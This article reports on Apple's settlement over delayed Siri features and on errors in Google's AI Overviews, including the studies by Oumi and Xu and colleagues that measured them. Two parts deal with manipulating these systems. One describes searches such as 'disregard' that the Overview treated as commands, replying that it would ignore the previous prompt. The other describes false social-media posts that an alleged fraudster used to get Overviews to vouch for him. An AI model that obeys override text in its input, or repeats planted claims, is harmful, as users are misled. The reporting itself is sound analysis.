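Apple told Reuters that it had settled claims about "the availability of two additional features" to concentrate on its work. The phrase makes the dispute sound smaller than it was, since Apple's campaign centred on Siri. The settlement cost Apple little, though. The $250 million averaged $6.74 per eligible phone, or about 0.6 percent of an average price of $1,110. Tsai thought $25 was little consolation for someone who had paid $800 or more for a phone to get features that never came, but he wasn't sure what would be fair. Apple could not simply extend the return period, because most buyers no longer had an old phone to go back to.

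The settlement pays only for the missing Siri features, so it does not compensate people who received false news summaries or the publishers whose names appeared on them. It also leaves open two cases that shareholders brought over the Siri delay, according to the plaintiffs' *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). One is a class action by investors, and the other is a suit on the company's behalf.

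### Whether the new Siri existed

In the *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement*, the plaintiffs' lawyers argued that Apple showed a fully working Siri "even though the feature did not yet exist". Apple answered that it had said from the outset that Apple Intelligence would arrive in stages, and that it had already delivered more than twenty features. Federighi said the new Siri was real software that failed to meet Apple's standard.

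The court papers contain some evidence that Apple's demonstration was not purely invented. In the settlement agreement, both sides state that the plaintiffs' investigation confirmed "the existence, development, and marketing" of the features. Apple's lawyers produced more than 14,000 documents, and the plaintiffs' lawyers interviewed an Apple employee. If Apple had invented the demonstration entirely, the plaintiffs would probably have found out, and they would have had a strong reason to use it in the negotiations.

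Apple had a version in its laboratories, but people who had bought the phone could not use it. Apple can fairly be criticised for advertising in September a feature that it could not yet make work dependably, and for letting the advertisements run until March. Engineers often misjudge how long the last part of a project will take, so the June announcement may have been an honest mistake. The advertisements are harder to excuse, because by September Apple knew that the feature was not on the phones in its shops and could have told buyers so with a short, visible "coming next year". It added a similar line in 2025, once it had postponed the features and the Division was asking questions.

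### How a free feature can pay

The new Siri is free, so like the summaries it could earn money for Apple only by helping to sell devices. When Apple announced it in June 2024, the only iPhones that could run it were the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, so other iPhone owners who wanted it needed a new phone. Apple's promise of the feature might lead some owners to replace a phone a year early, others to choose a more expensive model, and others to stay with Apple when they were considering a rival's phone. Apple writes the software once, so it earns its usual profit on each extra phone sold because of it.

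Apple launches its main phones in September, and many customers decide in the following months whether to buy one. A feature that Apple announces in June and advertises in September can influence that decision even if it arrives two years later, and the delay does not reverse the sale. Apple therefore has a strong reason to announce features early. The main restraint is that disappointed customers may not believe its next announcement.

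It is uncertain how many iPhones people bought because of the new Siri, and the best evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. The plaintiffs cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which prospective iPhone buyers were more interested in an upgraded Siri than in any other Apple Intelligence feature. That ranking doesn't show that the upgrade was a reason to buy a phone.

Their survey expert, Steven Gaskin, also estimated what the feature was worth to buyers. He used choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose repeatedly between described products that differ in features and price, and a statistical model uses their choices to estimate how much they value each feature. Gaskin compared an iPhone that "Includes Basic Siri" with one that "Includes an AI Enhanced Siri" and put the difference at 5.5 percent of the price. An economist, Colin Weir, used this figure and Apple's sales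 data to calculate a difference of $61.06 per phone, or about $2.26 billion in all. The settlement is about 11 percent of that total.

These figures probably overstate what buyers lost. The survey showed people Siri as one of a few items on a list, where it would attract more attention than in a shop. The plaintiffs' lawyers commissioned the work, and because the case settled, Apple never challenged it at trial. The model also assumed that the features would never arrive. Apple argued that delivering them would remove the damages entirely, and it had a precedent. In 2013 a California court refused to let buyers of Hewlett-Packard products sue as a group, partly because a software update had given them what they paid for. But Apple's argument understates the loss, because a phone wears out and loses value while its owner waits. Somebody who bought an iPhone 16 at launch and keeps it for four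 years will have the new Siri for half of that time.

Apple's statements are mixed on whether Apple Intelligence helped sell iPhones. Tim Cook, then chief executive, told investors in January 2025 that the iPhone 16 had done better against the previous year's phones in countries where Apple Intelligence was available. This is weak evidence that the feature increased sales, because mainland China was the largest market without it, and Apple was losing customers there to local rivals for other reasons. Worldwide, iPhone revenue fell by just under 1 percent in the quarter Cook was discussing, so Apple Intelligence had not set off a rush to upgrade. A year later, with the new Siri still unreleased, iPhone revenue rose by about 23 percent in the quarter after the iPhone 17 went on sale. In court, Apple argued that people buy new iPhones for many reasons unrelated to Siri.

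The sales figures support Apple's argument in court. They cannot rule out a smaller effect, because nobody knows how the iPhone 16 would have sold without the Siri campaign, and a premium of 1 or 2 percent would have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars in the United States alone. Apple must have expected some such effect when it built its advertising around Siri. Most likely, the promise helped a little, mostly with people who were already close to buying, and Apple lost few sales by breaking it.

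### What arrived with iOS 27

Apple released the new Siri in September 2026, 27 months after announcing it. According to Christoffel, it can search a user's messages, mail, calendar, notes and reminders, answer questions about what is on the screen, and take actions in apps. Apple promised these abilities in 2024. The new Siri also answers general questions, as a chatbot does, and has its own app where users can return to earlier conversations.

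According to Adorno (2026), in *All Apple Intelligence Features Coming In iOS 27*, Apple relied on custom versions of Google's Gemini, the model family that also generates AI Overviews, to deliver the features. Apple says most of the new features run on the device and the rest use servers designed to keep requests anonymous. Every phone covered by the settlement can run the free update, so buyers now have both the features and a claim to money.

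Early assessments were favourable but limited. Adorno wrote in June, based on the first test version, that Siri was "actually delivering what the company has always envisioned". Neither he nor Christoffel reports how often Siri completes a request correctly, which matters most for a feature that Apple delayed because of reliability problems. A useful test would give Siri several hundred ordinary requests, each repeated in different words, on phones filled with realistic messages and appointments, and separately count the times it did nothing and the times it did the wrong thing.

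### Why Apple held back Siri and released the summaries

Apple's reason for the delay is hard to reconcile with its release of notification summaries without a published error rate. If Apple was judging features by their reliability, it apparently held the summaries to a lower standard.

There is good reason to require more reliability from Siri's actions than from summaries. A false summary leaves the original message on the phone, but an email sent to the wrong April can't be taken back. Actions also involve several steps. To send a draft to April and Lilly, Siri has to understand the request, find the right draft, pick the right two contacts and operate the mail app. If each step independently works 95 percent of the time, all four succeed only about 81 percent of the time. A clumsy summary can still be of some use, but an assistant that fails about one time in five is worse than doing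 the job by hand.

The other likely reason, which is less flattering to Apple, is that it had more to lose from a bad Siri than from bad summaries, whatever the harm to others. People notice at once when Siri fails, and they blame Apple. They often don't notice a false summary, and when the BBC's name was on it, many would have blamed the BBC. Apple may also have had less choice than "held back" suggests, if the software failed too often for anyone to want it.

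Apple may have become more careful in early 2025, since it suspended the news summaries in January and postponed the new Siri features in March, but two decisions are too few to tell. Apple had advertised the Siri features even though they did not meet its standard for release.

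## Google's AI Overviews: launch, mistakes and repairs

Apple held back its new Siri, but Google released AI Overviews quickly. At Google's developer conference in May 2024, Liz Reid, the new head of Search, announced that the feature would reach hundreds of millions of Americans within a week. Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon* reported that Google aimed to reach more than a billion people by the end of the year.

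Within days, users were posting answers that were plainly wrong. One Overview suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day. Fortune (2024) described an answer that presented running with scissors as good exercise that would "improve your pores and give you strength". MIT Technology Review's *Why Google’s AI Overviews gets things wrong* described another that credited Andrew Johnson, an American president who died in 1875, with university degrees earned between 1947 and 2012.

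### Where the glue and the rocks came from

The suggestion to use glue came from the discussion site Reddit, where users had talked eleven years earlier about how to stop cheese sliding off pizza. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* compared one of the comments with the Overview. The commenter had promised that the glue would add "a little unique flavor" and had named a favourite brand of school glue. Those remarks show that the comment was a joke, but the answer that people shared left them out. It kept the advice to use about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue, which looks like any other kitchen tip.

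404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, whose title includes the commenter's username, connected the error with Google's agreement to pay Reddit that sum every year for its data. But the error could have happened without the agreement. Google's search engine had indexed Reddit for years, so a search about cheese and pizza could have brought up the thread.

The advice to eat rocks came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. In its article, geologists at Berkeley urge Americans to eat a daily serving of pebbles or gravel, hidden in peanut butter if necessary. ResFrac, a company that makes geological software, posted the text on its site in 2021 because the accompanying photograph showed one of its advisers. A computer could have guessed from The Onion's web address that the article was a joke, but this copy had the address of a company with expertise in geology.

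ResFrac added a note headed "Welcome to our AI visitors!" to its *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021). In the note, ResFrac calls the episode a case study in how satire can confuse language models in training. Training was probably not the cause, because the Overview listed ResFrac's page as a source, so Google's software had fetched it to answer the question.

### Google's explanation

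Reid responded at the end of May in a post subtitled "About last week", where she also wrote that Overviews generally don't hallucinate. She explained that Google had tested the feature extensively, using people who tried to provoke bad answers, samples of typical searches and a portion of live traffic. Millions of people then typed things the tests had not covered, including nonsense that some apparently meant to trick the feature.

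Reid blamed the rock answer on a "data void", a subject on which the web has little good material. Practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and the Overview linked to one of the few sites that addressed the question. She attributed the glue answer to jokes on forums, and conceded that the system had misread web pages in a small number of cases. She also complained of a very large number of faked screenshots, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

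Reid's explanation fits the rocks answer well but the pizza answer less well, because cheese sliding off pizza is a common problem that people look up. Even a rare question can come up often. If people make two billion searches a day, a question that accounts for one search in ten million is still asked 200 times daily. Google also chooses when to show an Overview, so if the only page it can find on a question is a joke, it can show only the ordinary results.

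Google partly accepted this in its repairs. In her post, Reid listed some of more than a dozen changes. Google improved its detection of nonsensical questions, cut back on satire and humour as sources, and limited the use of forum posts where they could mislead. It stopped showing Overviews for some searches where they had not helped, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health questions. For misread pages, she mentioned only unspecified improvements and the removal of individual answers that broke Google's rules.

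Most of the listed changes therefore control which questions get an Overview and which pages it draws on. That was sensible, because it is easier to keep jokes out of a language model's sources than to make the model recognise them. These changes do little to prevent an Overview from misstating what a serious page says.

Google never withdrew the feature, whereas Apple withdrew its news summaries eight months later. At the time, Overviews were labelled "Generative AI is experimental". Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that the label was too weak, that the product was definitely still a beta, and that Google should make it entirely optional until it was finished. Google has since moved away from making it optional.

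### One in seven million

The one error figure in Reid's post is that Google had found a violation of its content policies on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that brought up an Overview. This figure covers only policy violations, so it is much narrower than an overall error rate.

The policies concern content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise unacceptable. The false answer about Andrew Johnson's degrees harmed nobody, so it would presumably not count as a violation. Google counts each unique query once, however many people type it, so the figure doesn't give a user's chance of seeing a harmful answer. It also includes only the violations that Google found, and Reid did not explain how Google looked for them.

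If Overviews appeared on 70 million different queries and one in twenty contained a harmless falsehood, 3.5 million answers would be wrong. Google could still truthfully report fewer than ten violations.

Reid also wrote that Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that show a passage from a web page above the search results. She did not give an accuracy percentage for either.

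### Bad pages and misread pages

Software that fetches pages and then writes from them can fail at either step. Shah attributed the glue answer to the fetching. The Reddit comment matched the search because it was about cheese that would not stay on a pizza. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," he said, and the model that writes the answer does not check whether the text it receives is correct.

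An Overview can be wrong even when it draws on a good page. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The Overview answered that there had been one, Barack Obama. Obama is Christian. According to SlashGear's *6 Of The Worst Mistakes Google's New AI Overview Has Made*, the Overview cited two sources. One was the abstract of a chapter titled "Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?" in an Oxford University Press book. The other was a Pew Research Center article on presidents' religions, which does not mention Islam but notes that Obama belongs to no particular Christian denomination.

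According to Mitchell, the Overview gave the exact opposite of the chapter's meaning. The chapter's title is a question, but the answer reads as if it were a statement. Filtering out satire and forum posts would not have helped, because the sources were an academic publisher and a respected research centre, which are the kind Google wants. Anyone who judged the answer by its links would have had more reason to trust it than the advice about glue.

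Two good pages can also contradict each other. MIT Technology Review gives the example of a policy handbook and its updated version. If the software fetches both, the model may not be able to tell which is in force and may blend them into rules that never applied.

### Two parties under one name

The Andrew Johnson answer, which had him earning a degree 137 years after his death, probably combined true facts about different people. Many men called Andrew Johnson must have graduated in the twentieth century, and a page about graduates with that name would list their graduation dates. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this fault "entity conflation".

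Johnson's dates make the mistake obvious, but most mix-ups have no such clue. For example, two builders called Hartmann might work in the same city, one of whom went bankrupt and left houses half finished. If a customer looks up the other, the Overview might give the solvent builder's address, with a link to a trade directory, and then describe the bankruptcy, with a link to a newspaper. The customer can open both links and find both facts confirmed. Google splits one question into several searches, which may increase the risk, since a search for complaints about Hartmann will bring up pages on either firm.

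The builder may never learn why customers stopped calling. Publishers in Munich did find out about such a mix-up and went to court. Bonk (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* that the court held Google liable.

### Searches taken for conversation

On 22 May 2026, people who looked up "disregard" on Google got an AI Overview that read "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh." Android Authority's *Google's AI Overviews are so confused* (2026) found the same problem with "remember", "forget", "start" and "finished", and adding "definition" to the search did not help. MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) reported that the reply came with a large block of white space that hid the results underneath. Kagi, a rival search engine, showed the definition as usual.

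Language models generally receive the company's standing instructions, the fetched pages and the user's query all as text. Someone who types only "ignore" could be looking up the word or giving an order, and models trained for conversation tend to treat a short imperative as an order. A dictionary lookup cannot make this mistake, because it only matches the word against a list.

Google told MacRumors that the fault was unrelated to the new Search features it had announced that week. Reid gave a fuller account on a podcast in June. Google had been extending its definitions to many more words and languages, and some of the new words clashed with terms that the system treated as instructions. "The system thought it was a command instead of a definition," she said, according to PPC Land (2026). She added that Google had fixed the fault, which she considered low-stakes, and that it checks changes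 affecting medical and financial searches more closely before releasing them.

Whole phrases caused a similar fault. A Reddit user searched for "you mean a lot to me", expecting an explanation of the phrase, and the Overview replied that "the feeling is mutual". In *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, Mehta (2026) tried this and other endearments and got several similar replies, more often for general phrases than for specific idioms. Mehta also sent the phrase to the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. All three replied with thanks but, unlike the Overview, no affection.

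A flirtatious search result does little harm, but it is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that Overviews are based on top web results. No web page supports "the feeling is mutual", so in these cases the model evidently answered the user directly without using the search results.

### Pages written to deceive

The Reddit commenter and The Onion's writers were joking, but an Overview can also repeat falsehoods that people post to deceive readers.

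In August 2026 American prosecutors charged two men with wire fraud. *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026) alleges that one of them posed as a wealthy investor or as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, while courting women he met mostly through dating apps. It alleges that the two men then persuaded the women to put money into investments that did not exist. Investigators have identified 26 victims and traced about $1.3 million. Neither man has been convicted, and both are presumed innocent.

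Some of the women became suspicious and looked the man up online. According to a court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a genuine 49ers player because of his false posts on social media. He also allegedly used these results as proof. Revolt, an American entertainment site, cites a Los Angeles Times account of an Instagram post in which he showed an Overview that described him as a 49ers receiver and said, "That's not me, that's Google."

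Reid's "data void" helps explain how this could happen. Articles rarely report that a particular man does not play football, so the pages that connected his name with the team were largely his own. They looked sincere, so a filter for jokes would have let them through. A better check is the list of players that a professional team publishes. The absence of his name there is stronger evidence than any number of his own posts.

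The case is weaker evidence about Overviews than the headlines suggest. Prosecutors date the scheme from February 2022, more than two years before Google launched the feature, and the accused allegedly also used doctored videos and invented bank balances. The prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI. The passage from the court document attributes the false answers to his posts, but not to any plan to influence Google. He may have noticed the Overview and made use of it. Even so, the women who checked online were following the advice on Google's help page, and in some cases the check supported the lie.

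Google has clarified that its spam policies also apply to AI answers in Search, according to DemandSphere, a search-marketing company. Google can therefore act against pages written to manipulate Overviews once it recognises them.

### What Google has repaired

Google's 2024 changes targeted the answers about glue and rocks, but did not end the problem at once. On 12 June 2024, about two weeks after Reid's post, Fortune still ran a passage headed "'Glue in pizza' remains strong". Mehta notes that Google was also quick to fix a later fault, in which Overviews told some users that the year was still 2024. About a month after users discovered the "ignore" fault, Reid said Google had fixed it. By mid-June, Mehta had seen no fix for the affectionate replies.

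The same kinds of error have persisted after individual examples disappeared. In *Affidarsi ai risultati dell’IA per le ricerche su Google*, written for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, Toniolo (2026) advised readers in September 2026 not to rely on Overviews. She found that they still spread false or misleading information and sometimes lend credibility to conspiracy theories refuted years ago. In late October, Forrester described mixed-up parties as a current problem. Unsupported statements also remain common. In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reported a study by Xu and colleagues, which found that about one claim in nine lacked support in the cited pages.

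Google seems to expect errors to continue. In November 2026, its documentation for website owners included *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which covers how the company checks its answers and what owners can do if an Overview misattributes their content.

The remaining faults are hard to filter out. Google can exclude satirical sites and refuse to answer nonsense questions, but Overviews still misread pages and confuse names when the question is sensible and the sources are respectable. In 2024, Suzan Verberne, who works on language processing at Leiden University, suggested to MIT Technology Review that developers could train a model to recognise when it cannot answer a question and instruct it to judge the quality of each page before writing. Both measures would probably help, but they would also produce fewer Overviews, which Google may not want.

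As with Apple's summaries, these examples don't show how often Overviews are wrong. Jesse McCrosky, a Mozilla researcher who used to work at Google, wrote for the Mozilla Foundation that the reported problems were generally exaggerated, faked or deliberately provoked, though he found a few, including the Obama answer, seriously concerning. Reid advised anyone who doubted a screenshot to run the search themselves. That exposes some fakes, but it can't confirm a genuine answer that Google has since removed. A fairer test is to choose the searches before seeing any answers and then check them all. Anyone can run that test on Google, whereas Apple's summaries appear only on their owners' phones.

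## How often AI Overviews are wrong

Between October 2025 and April 2026, two groups tested Google's AI Overviews by choosing the searches first and then checking whatever came back. Oumi, an AI start-up working at the request of the New York Times, found that about 9 percent of answers were wrong. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of the statements in Overviews. The two figures measure different faults in different kinds of search.

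### Questions with a single answer

The New York Times published Oumi's results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and repeated them in February, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. AI Overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October and 91 percent in February.

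The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. People hired by OpenAI, which calls them AI trainers, wrote short questions with one indisputable answer that would stay the same for years, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

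The trainers also looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept only questions that at least one model failed to answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 38 percent on SimpleQA.

An Overview has an easier task because it can look things up, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. In Google's own test of Gemini 3, which the Times article mentions, the model gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time. Google said Overviews do better because they draw on search results first. If the two tests are roughly comparable, searching removes about two-thirds of the errors.

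A careful reader of the cited pages would have avoided some of the remaining errors. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the Overview gave 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. It cited a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the Overview reported no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's site, which lists him.

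### How Oumi marked the answers

According to *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's software opened a browser, searched for each question, expanded the Overview and took a screenshot, which another program converted to text. If no Overview appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the text with the reference answer. It graded only the answer to the question, so an Overview that gave the right year, for example, but got another detail wrong still counted as correct.

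The second check covered everything in the Overview. Oumi used its own model, HallOumi, which checks a text against its source documents one sentence at a time. According to Oumi (2025), it rates how well the documents support each sentence, points to the relevant passages and explains its verdict. Oumi trained it not to assume anything that the documents leave out. *Does the Citation Matter?*, a 2026 audit of health Overviews, used an open-source version of HallOumi. For the Times, Oumi used an unreleased successor, HallOumi++, which has finer labels such as "inferred", "embellishment" and "common knowledge".

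Google's citations often link to a specific passage in a page, and Oumi checked each Overview against only those passages. It excluded any Overview with a citation that did not link to a specific passage or that linked to one Oumi could not find. This left 1,609 Overviews in the February sample, of which 91 percent were correct. In 630 Overviews, or 39 percent of the sample, the answer was correct and the passages supported every sentence. Another 842 gave the correct answer but included at least one unsupported claim. A third of the 4,876 claims were unsupported.

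### From 37 to 56 percent

According to the Times article, correct answers became harder to confirm between October and February. The share that were not fully supported by the linked pages rose from 37 percent to 56 percent.

Webb's post gives the same two percentages for a much smaller comparison of the 158 questions for which Oumi obtained a usable Overview and usable citations in both rounds. The share of all 158 Overviews that were wrong fell from 11 to 6 percent between rounds, and the share that were correct but partly unsupported rose from 37 to 56 percent. Among correct Overviews alone, the partly unsupported share would be about 42 percent in the first round and 60 percent in the second.

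The rise from roughly 58 Overviews to 88 is too large to attribute to chance. But the 158 questions make up less than 4 percent of the benchmark, and they are not a typical sample, because Overviews did better on them in both rounds than on the full set. A test on more questions is needed to show whether the finding holds for Gemini 3 in general.

If it holds, one possible reason is that Gemini 3 relies more on what it learned in training, which would make it right more often without making the links more useful. Another is that it adds more background to each answer. Webb mentions reports that newer models that reason before answering hallucinate more, and wonders whether something similar is happening here.

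Oumi's method may also have overstated the problem. Webb acknowledges that nobody outside Google knows which text the model receives, and the model may also use other parts of a cited page, or pages it doesn't list. Oumi's test would count a fact three paragraphs below the cited passage as unsupported, although a reader who followed the link could find it by reading further.

### Google's objections

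A Google spokesperson told The Deep View that the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for.

The benchmark contains errors. When OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues traced 2.8 percent of the answers to real faults in the data, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later found wrong reference answers and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when towns in Colombia were founded. They cut the 4,326 questions down to a cleaner set of 1,000. When 1,218 questions remained, they dropped 145 because the answers were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That share is high partly because the team had deliberately kept questions that leading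 models failed, and questions with a wrong answer key are bound to be overrepresented among those.

These faults mostly lower the measured score. If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, an Overview that never made a mistake would score about 97 percent, and the real error rate would be closer to 6 percent than to the 9 percent Oumi measured. Webb adds that Gemini models' scores on the old and cleaned benchmarks are within about 3 points of each other. Google is right that the benchmark has errors, but they account for only part of the 9 percent.

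The objection to using AI graders is weak when they check accuracy, but stronger when they check grounding, meaning whether the cited sources support the answer. Deciding whether "1987" matches "11 May 1986" takes little judgement. Wei and colleagues read 300 verdicts by an automatic grader and disagreed with two. Haas and colleagues also use a model to grade their cleaned benchmark.

Deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is harder. On Oumi's own benchmark, the original HallOumi had a balanced accuracy of 74.8 percent, which is the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50. If one claim in five really lacked support, a checker that judged three in four of each kind correctly would rightly flag 15 percent of all claims and wrongly flag another 20 percent. It would report that 35 percent were unsupported, close to the 33 percent Oumi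 reported. The newer HallOumi++ is better, according to Webb, and a hand check of 25 accurate Overviews found no false positives and about 3 percent false negatives. But a checker that wrongly flagged one Overview in ten could still pass a test of 25 by luck. Oumi's grounding figures are therefore less certain than its accuracy figures. Oumi also sells tools for building such checkers, so it has a commercial interest in finding many unsupported claims.

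The objection that SimpleQA doesn't reflect everyday searches holds. Few people want to know when a Colombian town was founded, and Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, called this criticism "somewhat valid". It isn't clear whether this makes the measured error rate too high or too low. SimpleQA questions are obscure, which should make them harder than average, but they also have short, settled answers that someone has written down, which many real questions don't.

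SimpleQA also can't be used to detect errors about recent events, because all of its questions have answers that were fixed by the end of 2023. In one such error reported by the Times, a user asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, and the Overview replied that there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

Google makes the same argument about manipulated answers. Its spokesperson called most examples "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". In one example, Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a post that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship he had made up. A day later Google repeated the ranking. The spokesperson's description is fair for that search, but a rare search can matter a great deal to the person who makes it, as it did to the women who looked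 up the supposed 49ers player.

Google could settle much of this by publishing an error rate for a random sample of real searches, which only it can draw. David Bader told The Deep View that Google had not published comprehensive accuracy data that outsiders had verified. Until it does, Sap sees no alternative to testing AI Overviews as Oumi did, by typing questions into the ordinary search page.

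### Splitting Overviews into claims

To avoid artificial questions, Xu and colleagues collected the trending searches that Google publishes for the United States in 19 categories, every day for 40 days, and entered them in a browser with no history. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 Overviews, or 13.7 percent. They saved the text and links of each Overview and the full text of the pages it cited.

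Trending searches have no answer key, so the researchers checked whether the cited pages supported each Overview, rather than whether it was correct. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, first split each Overview into single facts that make sense on their own. For example, it split a short Overview about the 2026 NFL draft into 13 claims, including one for the dates and city, one for the venues, and one for each broadcaster. The same model then compared every claim with the cited pages and gave it one of five labels.

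Two of the labels mean the pages support the claim, either directly or in vaguer terms. The other three mark different failures. One Overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS, which none of its sources mentioned. Another described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it. A third dated a film to 2024, but its sources disagreed about the year.

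The cited pages supported 89.0 percent of 98,020 claims in AI Overviews. The other 11.0 percent were claims that the pages did not mention (7.0 percent), contradicted (2.7 percent) or disagreed about among themselves (1.4 percent). In 42 percent of Overviews the pages supported every claim, while in about 3 percent they supported fewer than half.

Two people checked the model's work at both stages. They reviewed all 1,379 claims the model had extracted from 100 Overviews and found 24 faulty, though none misstated the Overview. The model had also missed 273 facts, so the results cover roughly five-sixths of what Overviews stated. For the second stage, they judged 20 claims with each label afresh and agreed with the model on 98 of the 100. In both disagreements, the model had been too generous. This check was more thorough than Oumi's, which covered 25 Overviews, and it largely resolves the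 objection about AI graders for this study.

### Weather reports and social media

The checks could not catch two faults in the material the model received. The first affected weather searches. In the climate category, the cited pages appeared to support only 48 percent of claims, far below any other category. Many of those searches were for a forecast or a pollen count, which Google takes from live data feeds. Xu and colleagues saved the cited weather pages hours or days later, when the figures had changed, so a temperature that was correct at noon could be counted as unsupported by evening. Searches about school closures had the same problem. When the researchers removed the live-data searches from the other categories, the share of supported claims in jobs and education rose from 77 to 88 percent.

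The second fault was that the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, which often block automated visits. When an Overview took a fact from a YouTube video, the model had no access to the source and labelled the fact as absent.

Overviews that cited at least one such site contained 5,658 unsupported claims. Even if the missing pages supported every one of them, which is very unlikely, 5.3 percent of all claims would still lack support. The true rate is probably between 5.3 and 11.0 percent, though the lower figure is not a strict minimum because it probably still includes some live weather claims.

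Support varied less by topic than one might expect. Excluding live-data searches, it was between 86 and 95 percent in 18 of the 19 categories, with health at the top. Overviews were no more reliable in categories where Google rarely shows them, although Google presents this caution as a safeguard.

### Good sources, until the top of the page

Google argues that Overviews can be trusted partly because of the quality of the pages they use. Xu and colleagues measured that quality with a credibility score from 0 to 1, which combines several sets of expert and public ratings of websites. Reuters scores 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. The pages that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the links on the first page of results for the same searches. Social media and similar sites supplied 14 percent of the links in Overviews and half of the first-page links.

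But few people read a whole page of results. When the researchers counted only links near the top, the advantage shrank and then reversed:

| First-page links counted | Average score, first page | Average score, Overview |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| First ten | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| First five | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| First three | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| First link only | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The differences in credibility at the top of the results are small, and the score covers only about 60 percent of the pages Overviews cite and half of the ordinary links. Still, people who used to click the first result were reading a slightly more credible site than the average Overview source.

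Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found a similar pattern in December 2025 using website popularity, which is a rough guide to reliability. The first ordinary result came from one of the thousand most popular websites in 53 percent of their searches, compared with 40 percent for the first source in an Overview.

Citing better sources would not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited pages had little to do with whether they supported the claims. The Times article reports a similarly weak link between credibility and accuracy. Facebook was the second most cited site in Oumi's test, and Overviews cited it in 5 percent of correct answers and 7 percent of incorrect ones.

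### Why 9 and 11 percent are different things

The same answer could pass one study's test and fail the other's. The advice to eat a small rock every day would have passed the Washington University test, because the cited page did recommend it, and would have failed only a test with an answer key.

The two percentages are also shares of different things. Oumi's 9 percent is a share of answers, with one answer per question, while the 11 percent is a share of individual claims, and a typical Overview had about a dozen claims.

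| | Webb, Gemini 3 round | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Benchmark questions with known answers | Trending searches in the United States |
| Overviews checked for support | 1,609 | 7,491 |
| Text used for the check | Cited passages only | Full cited pages, except social media |
| Average claims per Overview | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong answers | 9% | Not measured |
| Claims without support | 33% | 11% |
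| Overviews with every claim supported | 39% (and answer correct) | 42% |

The studies' results are closest in the last row, where both found that about four Overviews in ten had no unsupported claims. Each claim in the Washington University sample was much more likely to have support, but each Overview had four times as many claims, and so more chances to include an unsupported one. The four-in-ten figure is the fairest for someone relying on a whole Overview, while the 9 percent figure is more useful to someone who needs only a date or a name.

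Neither study gives the share of Overviews that would mislead a reader. Some unsupported claims are true and harmless, such as a remark that Paris is in France. Oumi did not check the accuracy of the extra claims around an answer, and some of them must have been false.

### Fifty-one million errors an hour

Most press coverage turned Oumi's percentage into a number of errors. The calculation multiplies the number of searches by the share that produce an Overview and the share of Overviews that are wrong. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search produced an Overview and 9 percent of Overviews were wrong, there would be about 51 million errors an hour. There would be about 26 million if half of searches produced one, and about 7 million if 13.7 percent did, which is the rate for trending searches.

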